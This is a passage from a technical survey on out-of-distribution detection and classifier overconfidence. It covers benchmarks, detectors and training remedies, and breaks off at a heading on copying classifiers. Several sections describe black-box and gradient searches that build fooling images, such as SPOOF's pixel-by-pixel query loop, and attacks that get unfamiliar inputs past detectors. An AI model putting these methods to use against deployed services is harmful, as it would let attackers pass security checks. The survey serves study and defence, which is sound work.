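For a classifier, the best constant guess is the class frequencies. Let π(k) be the share of training examples in class k. A network that always outputs the probabilities q(k) has an average cross-entropy loss of

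L = −(sum over k of π(k) × ln q(k))

which is lowest when q(k) = π(k) for every class. Suppose half the training images show cats, 30% dogs and 20% horses. Always answering 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives a loss of 1.03. An even split gives 1.10, and a confident constant answer of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 1.55.

When classes are unbalanced, a classifier's confidence may level off well above an even split as inputs become less familiar. If 90% of the images in a skin-lesion dataset are benign, the best constant guess is "benign" with 0.9 confidence, which a doctor could easily mistake for a well-founded answer. An outsider might also infer the class frequencies from this constant guess.

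Kang and colleagues scored unfamiliarity by how surely a small separate model could pick out the shifted inputs, from 0.5 if the two sets look the same to 1 if it separates them perfectly. For drift in classifiers, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output p and the class frequencies:

D = sum over k of p(k) × ln(p(k) / π(k))

D is zero when the two match. It was computed for each input and then averaged, so a set of confident answers spread evenly over the classes would not count as drift.

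The tests included corrupted photographs, sketches, photographs of furniture, skin lesions from patients in different countries, and Amazon reviews by different users. The drift appeared in classifiers, in models that predicted a number, and in models that predicted the reward for each possible action.

The drift is compatible with the high confidence that Hein and colleagues measured, because a fall in D shows the direction of the drift but not how far it goes. For a ten-class classifier with balanced classes that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine, D is 1.99 at a confidence of 0.95 and 1.36 at 0.80. That is a clear move towards the class frequencies, but 0.80 is still eight times the 0.10 of an even split.

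The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the rest. Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified, in order to make the shift larger. Misclassified examples tend to have lower confidence even without any shift, so this selection alone could have caused some of the drift.

### Features that shrink and features that grow

Kang and colleagues propose that the features of unfamiliar inputs shrink until the biases determine most of the output. They tested this by setting the input's contribution at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases affected the output, and the result was close to the class frequencies. They found the same shrinkage in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

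An invented example shows how much the size of the features affects confidence. Suppose the features of a cat photograph contribute 4, 2 and 1 to the scores for cat, dog and horse, and the biases are equal. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.84. If the features shrink to a tenth of their size, as they might for a sketch, the probability falls to 0.39, close to an even three-way split. If they triple, as they might when the input is scaled up, it rises to 0.997.

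Kang and colleagues also found inputs that don't follow the pattern. When they altered digits adversarially to make an MNIST classifier fail, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the class frequencies. In a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the image produced the expected drift, but adding random specks had the opposite effect, with predicted ages rising as the specks increased. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They can't fully explain when the drift is reliable. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because it was more confident on smoothed noise than on unfamiliar photographs.

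When an ordinary classifier's predictions drift towards its best constant guess on unfamiliar inputs, it still can't refuse to answer, because that guess is a distribution over the known classes. Kang and colleagues trained other models to predict rewards: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant guess is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a model that drifts towards it abstains. These models abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never did, even when the researchers gave them the same option.

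### Current benchmarks

Many detection papers now use OpenOOD, a shared suite of datasets that divides unfamiliar inputs into near-OOD and far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD images show other everyday objects, and the far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenes. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 existing detectors and several versions of their own detector, FOLD, in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The table averages the detectors' AUROCs over the datasets in each group and compares plain confidence with the best detector for that group. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes of photographs, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes.

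| Training data | Near-OOD, confidence | Near-OOD, best detector | Far-OOD, confidence | Far-OOD, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.901 | 0.942 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.760 | 0.790 | 0.852 | 0.957 |

All of these networks are ResNets, a standard design from the 2010s. The results for plain confidence come from the 2023 edition of OpenOOD and are a little better than those of Hein and colleagues. On house numbers, for example, a CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.850 in the earlier results.

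Newer detectors help mostly with far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, the best one raises the far-OOD AUROC by about ten percentage points and the near-OOD AUROC by three. The table also overstates their advantage, because it shows the best detector for each comparison, chosen after the results were known, and seven different detectors account for the eight best results. ASH, which removes weak activations before computing a score, has the highest average on ImageNet-1K, at 0.887. On CIFAR-10 it averages 0.774, well below the 0.898 of plain confidence.

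A dedicated detector can still accept far fewer unfamiliar images than plain confidence does. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On CIFAR-10, plain confidence then accepted an average of 58% of unfamiliar images, while their best detector accepted 13%. On ImageNet, the figures were 65% and 17%. These averages come mostly from images very unlike the training data. On a near-OOD test, which involved telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, their method improved only marginally on an existing detector.

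Part of the improvement comes from using information that softmax discards. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores:

E = ln(exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K)))

The energy score E, unlike the softmax probabilities, falls when all the class scores fall together. In the three-class example from the first section, the energy score is 4.17 for the cat and 3.10 for the house number, although confidence was higher for the house number. In Hassan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, replacing confidence with the energy score cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 58% to 36%.

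Hassan and colleagues multiply the energy score by a measure of how strongly the network's last feature map responds to the image. Because a higher score means "familiar", this helps only if familiar images generally produce stronger responses, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that features shrink on unfamiliar images. But Hassan and colleagues also had to cap the strongest responses, because unfamiliar images can make a few units react abnormally strongly. Features can shrink overall while a few very active units keep confidence high.

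Feature-based detectors measure how far an input is from the training data in the network's internal features. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the closest training examples. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the average features of a class, giving less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot. An input can be far from the training data by these measures and still receive high confidence, because confidence depends only on the differences between class scores. For example, if an image of a house number has features unlike those of any training image but they strongly favour "dog", the classifier reports high confidence, while a feature-based detector can still flag the image. These detectors need access to the network's internal features, so the owner of a service can run them but someone with only query access cannot.

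### Large pretrained vision models

Much of the recent progress comes from better features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are large image models that learn from unlabelled photographs, and CLIP learns from images paired with text. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) reports that plain confidence on ImageNet-200 has an AUROC of 0.956 with DINOv2, 0.945 with DINOv3 and 0.880 with a mid-sized CLIP model. The ResNet in Park and colleagues' tests averaged 0.874.

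Plain confidence is hard to beat when the features are good enough. The best feature-based score for DINOv2 reached 0.963, less than a percentage point above confidence. For the mid-sized CLIP model, a nearest-neighbour score did much worse than confidence, at 0.619, although a variant of the Mahalanobis score reached 0.907. The feature-based scores were computed from only 50 images per class, which may have hurt their performance.

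Near-OOD images remain harder to detect. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect AUROCs on many smaller benchmarks. On the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, a large DINOv3 model with a Mahalanobis score reached 0.865 and 0.908, a moderate gain over the 0.804 and 0.863 that a ResNet's plain confidence had reached on the same sets.

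Training on the known classes can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 was a strong detector without tuning, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K worsened its results on three of four unfamiliar datasets. This may be because fine-tuning favors features that separate the known classes and does nothing to preserve other features.

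The meaning of "unfamiliar" is less clear for models trained on very large image collections, such as DINOv2, because those collections may contain the test images or others much like them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) excluded such models from its experiments for this reason. A house number can be outside the classes of a classifier built on DINOv2 even though DINOv2 was trained on thousands of images of house numbers.

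### Problems with the benchmarks

Images that are less like the training data can be harder to detect as out-of-distribution. With plain confidence as the detector on CIFAR-100, the AUROC is 0.803 on near-OOD images and 0.778 on far-OOD images, and the hardest set in either group is handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs. OpenOOD split the CIFAR test sets into near and far by image content, but it split the ImageNet sets by how hard they were to detect, so the worse results on near-OOD images for ImageNet follow from how the groups were chosen.

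Anthony and colleagues found a more specific exception. They trained skin-lesion classifiers on images without ink marks, then tested 40 detectors on images with them. They ran similar tests on chest X-rays and factory parts. Although red ink resembles the lesions more than black ink does, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink. The researchers also recoloured objects in the images and found that the effect was not just due to other differences between the groups.

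Feature-based detectors' performance fell more than that of confidence-based ones when colours changed. A proposed explanation is that the network's features vary a lot with colour during training, and the Mahalanobis score discounts deviations in those directions. A detector that does better on standard benchmarks can therefore be the worse choice for a particular kind of unfamiliar input.

Benchmark results also depend on how carefully researchers prepare the data. OpenOOD removed 1,203 images from one near-OOD dataset because they duplicated CIFAR images, and 1,305 far-OOD images because they showed known classes. Park and colleagues note that some earlier studies tuned their detectors on the test data, which makes the results look better than they would be on new inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from the ImageNet-1K validation set, the usual source of familiar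 ones.

FPR95 figures are also risky to compare across papers, because they depend on which group counts as positive. Some researchers fix the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts at 95%, but others could instead fix the share of unfamiliar inputs that it catches. AUROC is the same either way.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors based on uncertainty or distance in feature space measure the wrong thing, because neither is the same as unfamiliarity. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog deserves low confidence even though both classes were in the training data. A wolf shown to a classifier of household animals may have almost the same features as a dog. They argue that larger models, more data and training on unrelated images don't remove these errors.

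The DINOv2 results show that better features can greatly reduce errors on current benchmarks. But if a network's features for a wolf and a dog are identical, still no score computed from those features can separate them. Such cases should be most common in near-OOD tests, where progress has been slowest.

### Where "overconfident" is the right word

Classifiers can fairly be called overconfident on inputs that belong to none of their classes. A ten-class network averages 0.80 confidence on house numbers, and a 100-class network averages 0.57, which is 57 times an even split, even though none of the classes they can choose is correct. A user who takes either number as the chance of a correct answer will be badly misled.

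Networks can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones to some extent. Hein and colleagues tested 19 combinations of an ordinary network and a set of unfamiliar images or plain noise, and in every one the average confidence was lower than on the network's own test images. Near-certainty on meaningless inputs is typical mainly when someone has searched for such inputs or scaled them up.

When unfamiliar images belong to known classes, a classifier's confidence should be compared with its accuracy, and some recent models do well on this measure. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested image classifiers on corrupted and unusually difficult photographs. Older models became more overconfident. Newer ones shifted only slightly toward overconfidence, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, remained underconfident even under severe shifts. The newer models' calibration error was lower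 on corrupted photographs than on clean ones. This can happen when a model starts out underconfident, because its accuracy falls closer to its confidence.

Modern models are still overconfident on unfamiliar inputs in some fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large satellite-image models under simulated cloud. One had a calibration error of 0.400 under heavy cloud, and temperature scaling left it at 0.403. The temperature had been fitted to clear images, so it did not account for cloud. Averaging several classifiers helped only partly.

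Recent work on text mostly tests whether language models' confidence matches how often their answers are right. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one set of questions and measured its calibration on three others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. On a set of short factual questions, its method had a higher calibration error than a competing method but was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Every question in these tests has a correct answer, so the results are little help in predicting how confident a text classifier will be on a document that belongs to none of its classes.

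Overconfidence is only part of the detection problem. Temperature scaling changes how confident a network is overall, but in Park and colleagues' tables it moved the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 only from 0.786 to 0.795. Lowering a classifier's confidence on all inputs leaves most of the overlap between its confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

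## Searching for meaningless inputs that score high confidence, and training against them

An attacker can search for inputs that a classifier labels with near certainty, using only the confidence scores that a service returns. The attacker picks a target class, changes an image slightly, sends it, and keeps the change if the target's probability rises. After enough rounds, this often produces a fooling input, which is meaningless to people but which the classifier assigns to the target class with near certainty.

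### Evolved images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this search with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, it kept the image to which the network had so far given the highest probability. In each round it copied one of these images at random, changed the copy slightly and showed it to the network. If the network gave the copy a higher probability for any class than it had given that class's current image, the copy replaced that image. Anyone repeating the search needs the network's soft labels but doesn't need access to its weights.

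In one version, the algorithm changed pixels directly, which produced images like television static. In the other, it evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, and these tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced meaningless images that LeNet, a small digit classifier trained on MNIST, labeled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changing pixels directly, the median confidence across classes was only 21.6%, although 45 classes had reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

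The dog and cat classes had the lowest scores. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that ImageNet has many dog breeds among its classes, so a pattern that raises one breed's score may also raise the scores of similar breeds, and softmax then splits the probability between them. The other is that the network had seen more dogs and cats than anything else and was less overfitted on them.

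An attacker with the weights can use the gradient instead of trial and error. The gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the target class's probability, so the attacker can change all the pixels at once in the direction that raises that probability. Nguyen and colleagues reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet this way too.

All these images have valid pixel values, so the theorem about scaling inputs without limit does not account for them. Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, and a class's region can be much larger than the part real examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence even if it is far from every real example.

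### SPOOF

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) reduced the search to a few lines of code. Its method starts from a black image. At each step it picks a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, sets that channel to a random value, and queries the classifier. It keeps the change only if the target's confidence rises. Like the evolutionary search, it needs soft labels.

They allowed 50,000 queries for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (an image transformer).

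| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Target classes reached | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 75.4% | 89.1% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 96.0% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 100% | 3.62% |

The headline figures are medians. The means for the two convolutional networks are lower because confidence stayed well below 100% for a minority of classes. The success rate also seems to count any class that ranked first, whatever its confidence. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the 2014 pixel search on AlexNet, they reported a success rate of 65.4% but a median confidence of only 25.9%.

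The theorem about ReLU networks does not cover transformers, yet the transformer was the easiest of the three to fool. Its median confidence reached 95% after 13,700 queries per class.

SPOOF takes little computing time, but its advantage in queries is less clear. On ResNet-50, it did much better than the older searches, which reached medians of about 80% with the same 50,000 queries per class. But on the transformer, the 2014 pixel search had already reached a median of 95.1% with 8,000 queries per class. That figure is an average of eight million queries over all 1,000 classes, so an attacker interested in a single class might need more than 8,000. Anyone attacking a paid service would care more about the number of queries than about hours on a graphics card.

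The search also depends on detecting very small changes in probability. With 1,000 classes, an even split gives each class 0.001, so a typical early step might, for illustration, raise the target's probability from 0.00080 to 0.00081. A service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.00 both times, so SPOOF rejects the change. A service that returns only the top few classes would usually leave out the target. These limits would hinder SPOOF at the start, though an attacker might get around them by starting from an image for which the target's probability is already high enough to be reported.

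### Searching with an image generator

Fooling inputs don't have to look like noise. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, searched among pictures of faces for ones that a classifier would label as, say, an aeroplane. They trained StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, on either photographs of people or cartoon faces. If G(z) is the picture made from the numbers z, and t is the target class, the search looks for the z that minimises

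−ln p(t | G(z))

An attacker with the weights can follow the gradient of this loss. An attacker with soft labels can use Powell's method, which improves z along one direction at a time and needs only the value of the loss. Neither attacker needs any of the victim's training data.

With soft labels and at most 25,000 queries per picture, the search succeeded in 83% to 97% of attempts on CIFAR-10 classifiers and 62% to 92% on classifiers of German traffic signs. With access to the weights, it succeeded in at least 97% of attempts. These rates come from only ten attempts per class, and some classes were much harder than others. For one traffic-sign network, the soft-label search succeeded in one of ten attempts on the hardest class.

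The search counted as a success, and stopped, as soon as the target class scored highest, so the results are only weak evidence of how confident the classifiers were.

Hu and Pang also tested attacks that use only hard labels. These attacks can start from an image that already gets the target label and move it step by step towards a chosen face, checking that the label doesn't change. The most successful one worked on 98% of the face photographs against a CIFAR-10 classifier but only 25% against a traffic-sign classifier, where the generator search reached 92%. The comparison favours the generator because it could produce any face, while the hard-label attacks had to stay within 8/255 of the original value at every pixel.

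In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained a new generator against each victim classifier to produce fooling images for any requested class. The training loss rewards confidence in that class and penalises images whose features are too alike. The attack needs the victim's weights because the loss is backpropagated through the victim to train the generator.

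Suhail and Sethi tested small classifiers for MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. The classifiers assigned near-perfect confidence to the sample images, but Suhail and Sethi give no average over many images and no measure of how far the images are from the training data. The work adds little evidence on how easy classifiers are to fool, though a trained generator could make large numbers of such images without a new search for each one.

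### What the attacker gains

A successful search gives the attacker an input that the system accepts as a chosen class. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a pattern could pass as a face, a fingerprint or a voice at a security check without making people nearby suspicious. Setting a minimum confidence would not prevent this, because the attacker can keep searching until an input meets it.

The attacker also learns that the classifier assigns this region of the input space to the target class, though this may reveal little about what real members of the class look like. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' patterns contained recognisable fragments, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. People could often see the connection once they knew the label, but would not have guessed the label from the picture. SPOOF's nearly black images with scattered coloured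 pixels reveal even less, which is one reason it is difficult to reconstruct a class's appearance from confidence scores.

Fooling images can also work on networks other than the one that guided the search. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The second ImageNet network gave the same label to 64% of the first one's fooling images, and the second MNIST network did so for 46%. Both networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for 6% of the ImageNet images and 27% of the MNIST images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to about one fooling image in five.

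This could help an attacker who sees only hard labels. They could build fooling images on their own network, where all the probabilities are visible, and send them to the victim's network in the hope that some also fool it. However, the networks in each MNIST and ImageNet pair were trained on the same data, and a real attacker may not have the victim's training data.

Averaging several networks makes the search harder but does not stop it. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three ImageNet networks and still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

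### Retraining with an extra class

The obvious response to fooling images is to put them in a new class and retrain the network. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with their patterned images, then ran the search again on the retrained network.

Retraining on fooling images failed on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the cycle 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and each new network was still 99.99% confident on newly evolved images. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence on evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network had learned something general about such patterns, since it also assigned 45 of 70 patterned pictures from an art website to the class added for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten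 digits.

Gupta and colleagues got a less encouraging result on ImageNet. They added a class of 10,000 fooling images but retrained only the final layer of each network. With the same patterned search as in 2014, AlexNet's median confidence fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network, so freezing the earlier layers may explain the difference. When those layers are frozen, the features stay the same and the final layer can only weigh them differently.

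Retraining slowed SPOOF but did not stop it. The retrained networks ended with median confidences of 97% to nearly 100%, but these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Gupta and colleagues had raised the limit to 150,000 queries per class. Retraining succeeded most clearly against the pixel-based evolutionary search on ResNet-50, where the median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%.

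### Outlier exposure

Training can also ask for an even split on unfamiliar inputs, without adding a class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, do this with a large collection of unrelated real examples. Their loss is

average over training examples (x, y) of −ln p(y | x)
+ λ × average over unrelated examples x′ of [−(1/K) × sum over k of ln p(k | x′)]

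The first line is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the classifier gives each of the K classes probability 1/K, and λ sets its weight (0.5 for images). With ten classes, the bracket is 2.30 when all the probabilities are equal and 4.06 when one class has probability 0.9 and the others share the rest equally.

Hendrycks and colleagues took trained classifiers and trained them with this loss for a few more passes through the data. For the small-image classifiers, the unrelated examples came from 80 million pictures collected from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. The larger-image classifiers used ImageNet pictures from other classes, and the text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. The test sets came from sources the networks had not seen. The table gives the average AUROC of plain confidence.

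| Training data | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Movie reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

On CIFAR-10, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images wrongly flagged 34.9% of the familiar ones before outlier exposure and 9.5% after it. The house-number classifier's unrelated training examples were only natural photographs, but it also got better at detecting quite different inputs, such as emojis and letters from street signs.

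The unrelated examples have to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise instead, the classifier quickly memorised the distortion and did not get better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar input.

### Plain and adversarial noise training

Hein and colleagues used noise for a different reason. They wanted a remedy that did not depend on choosing a dataset of unfamiliar images, so they trained on the same kind of smoothed noise that they used in their tests. In the plain form, the loss is

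average over training examples (x, y) of −ln p(y | x)
+ λ × average over noise images z of [max over k of ln p(k | z)]

The bracket is the logarithm of the confidence on z. With ten classes, it ranges from −2.30 for an even split to nearly 0 for near-certainty. The experiments set λ to 1 and used noise for half of every training batch.

Training on random noise leaves gaps. A small CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a network can give an even split on every noise image it has seen while staying confident on slightly different ones. The adversarial form therefore replaces each noise image with the worst image nearby:

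average over training examples (x, y) of −ln p(y | x)
+ λ × average over noise images z of [max over u near z, max over k, of ln p(k | u)]

Each pixel value in u may differ from the one in z by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training cannot find the u with the highest confidence exactly, so it takes 40 small gradient steps towards higher confidence and uses the result. These extra steps make each training step much slower.

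The table shows average confidence on CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues produced the optimised noise in the last row by running the same search for 200 steps. The search requires access to the model's weights.

| Inputs | Ordinary training | Plain noise training | Adversarial noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
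| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not suffer: the test error was 8.87% with ordinary and plain noise training and 8.44% with the adversarial form.

Plain noise training made classifiers split their confidence perfectly evenly across the classes on the kind of noise it used, but the search still found similar noise that scored 0.985 confidence. Adversarial training removed most of this overconfidence, even though the search was five times as long in testing as in training. The digit classifier was an exception, since plain noise training alone reduced its confidence on optimised noise to 0.102.

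Compared with ordinary training, neither form of noise training made any real difference on CIFAR-100 photographs, where average confidence was 0.761 with plain noise and 0.764 with adversarial noise. The networks seem to have learned to recognise images that lack the structure of a photograph. That does not help with a photograph of an unknown object, which has the same kinds of edges, textures and shading as the training images. Hein and colleagues also observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the familiar ones. Robustness to an adversarial search near noise is therefore no evidence that a network will give low confidence on unknown objects.

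### Training on ambiguous images

Training on images closer to the known classes might work better for that second problem. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) generate images that blend features of different training images, and train the classifier to assign equal probability to every class for them.

An autoencoder first compresses every training image into a code, a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. Optimal transport, a method for mapping one distribution onto another with the least total movement, then divides a simple space, such as a uniform cube, into cells of equal probability, one for each code. Crossing from one cell to the next switches abruptly from one training image to another. Tang and colleagues pick the 10% of boundaries where the codes on either side point in the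 most different directions, mix the two codes, and turn the mixture back into an image. These images make up half of each training batch.

They compared the result with earlier remedies on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 throughout. The table gives average confidence, except in the last row.

| Inputs | Ordinary training | Adversarial noise training | Outlier exposure | Ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
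| House numbers | 84.2% | 82.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 86.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 77.2% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 30.4% |
| Optimised noise | 98.9% | 10.0% | 91.2% | 26.4% |
| Test error | 5.79% | 6.87% | 6.80% | 7.52% |

The ambiguous images lowered confidence on unfamiliar photographs more than either older method did. CIFAR-100 remained the hardest case. A threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 63% of CIFAR-100 images, but only 1% of the house-number images. Outlier exposure did little to lower confidence on optimised noise, although it trains on a far more varied set of images than noise training does.

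Adversarial noise training barely changed confidence on house numbers here, whereas Hein and colleagues saw it fall to 0.263. The two experiments used different networks and may have used different noise. Whatever the reason for the difference, noise training did not reliably lower confidence on house numbers.

Tang and colleagues' method raised the test error from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet, although they say it does not sacrifice accuracy. The ImageNet gains were modest. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, average confidence fell from 43.8% to 35.0% and the FPR95 fell from 66.8% to 64.0%.

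On familiar ImageNet photographs, average confidence rose from 79.7% to 88.9% while accuracy fell to 73.6%, so the network became more overconfident on its own classes. Tang and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.027 for this network, which is inconsistent with those averages because the error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.15 here. The method is motivated by geometry but doesn't guarantee any limit on the trained classifier's confidence.

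### Attacks on detectors

A service can run a separate detector and refuse inputs that look unfamiliar. But the detector's output also depends on the input, so an attacker can search for inputs that both get past the detector and reach the target class. Sehwag and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested 11 networks on three image datasets and found that the leading detectors of the time were not robust to unfamiliar images altered in this way. Against five defences designed for altered familiar images, attacks that started from unfamiliar images reached their target class up to four times as often as attacks that started from familiar ones.

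*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) studied a detector that uses a network's largest raw score to judge whether an image is familiar. The network knew 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet and had to reject the other 180. Without an attack, the AUROC was 0.83. An attacker with access to the weights could reduce it to 0.12 with a single gradient step that raised the scores of unfamiliar images. Repeated small steps reduced it to 0.01, which means that almost every unfamiliar image scored higher than the familiar ones. Lowering the scores of familiar images was less effective, giving an AUROC of 0.34 after one step and 0.06 after repeated steps, perhaps because the attacker has to suppress several classes at once instead of raising one. The study covers only one small network.

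Soft labels can be enough for an attacker to find unfamiliar images that a network accepts. Hu and Pang ran their generator search against a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure, which had accepted only 0.11% of unfamiliar images when not under attack. The search got past the detector and reached the target class in 35% of attempts with photographic faces and 63% with cartoon faces. Against a similar network for traffic signs, it succeeded in only 7% and 6% of attempts, respectively.

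The same experiment shows why a low success rate is weak evidence of safety. Hu and Pang's search with the weights succeeded in only 13% of attempts with cartoon faces on the CIFAR-10 network. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker with soft labels can, so the true vulnerability was at least 63%, and the lower figure reflects a poor search. For photographic faces, switching optimisers raised the success rate from 27% to 49%.

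### Smoothing the detector's score

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a method that adds random noise to inputs to make a detector harder to manipulate. It works with an already trained network and any existing detection score. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of the input, scores each one, and takes the median. To change the median, an attacker has to change the scores of about half the copies.

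ROSS also measures how much the scores vary between copies, using the median distance s from m. Stoica and colleagues expect familiar inputs to have more stable scores. The final score is

S = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) × (1 + λ/s)

where c is a threshold that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed, and λ is 0.05 in the main tests. Suppose c is 0.80 and two inputs both have a median of 0.95 (invented numbers). If s is 0.01 for the first, its final score is 0.80 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.70. If s is 0.10 for the second, its score is 0.80 + 0.15 × 1.5 = 1.03. An input whose median is below c gets no bonus for stability, because some very unfamiliar inputs have scores that are low but steady.

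The next table gives the AUROC of plain confidence, with and without ROSS, when an attacker who has the model's weights alters unfamiliar images to raise their scores. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to the amount shown.

| Training data | Largest change | Plain confidence | Confidence with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.578 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.251 | 0.700 |
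| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.038 | 0.527 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 0.431 | 0.611 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 0.218 | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.057 | 0.375 |

ROSS is a large improvement on an undefended detector, but at 8/255 it is barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and worse than guessing on CIFAR-100. It also lowers performance somewhat when there is no attack. With a score based on output entropy, the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 inputs was 0.847 at the noise level used in these tests, compared with 0.912 at a quarter of that noise.

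The assumption about stability does not always hold either. On CIFAR-100, stability alone had an AUROC of 0.34, so familiar images tended to have less stable scores than unfamiliar ones. The full method did no better than the median alone on this dataset, which suggests most of its robustness there comes from the smoothing.

ROSS has no certificate, meaning a proof that every change below a given size leaves the decision intact. The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the original score. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS's own score, but this worked less well than attacking the original. They found that black-box attacks could not reliably fool ROSS with changes of up to 8/255. These tests don't cover searches like SPOOF, which have no limit on how much they may change an image.

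## Copying a classifier with inputs from outside its training data

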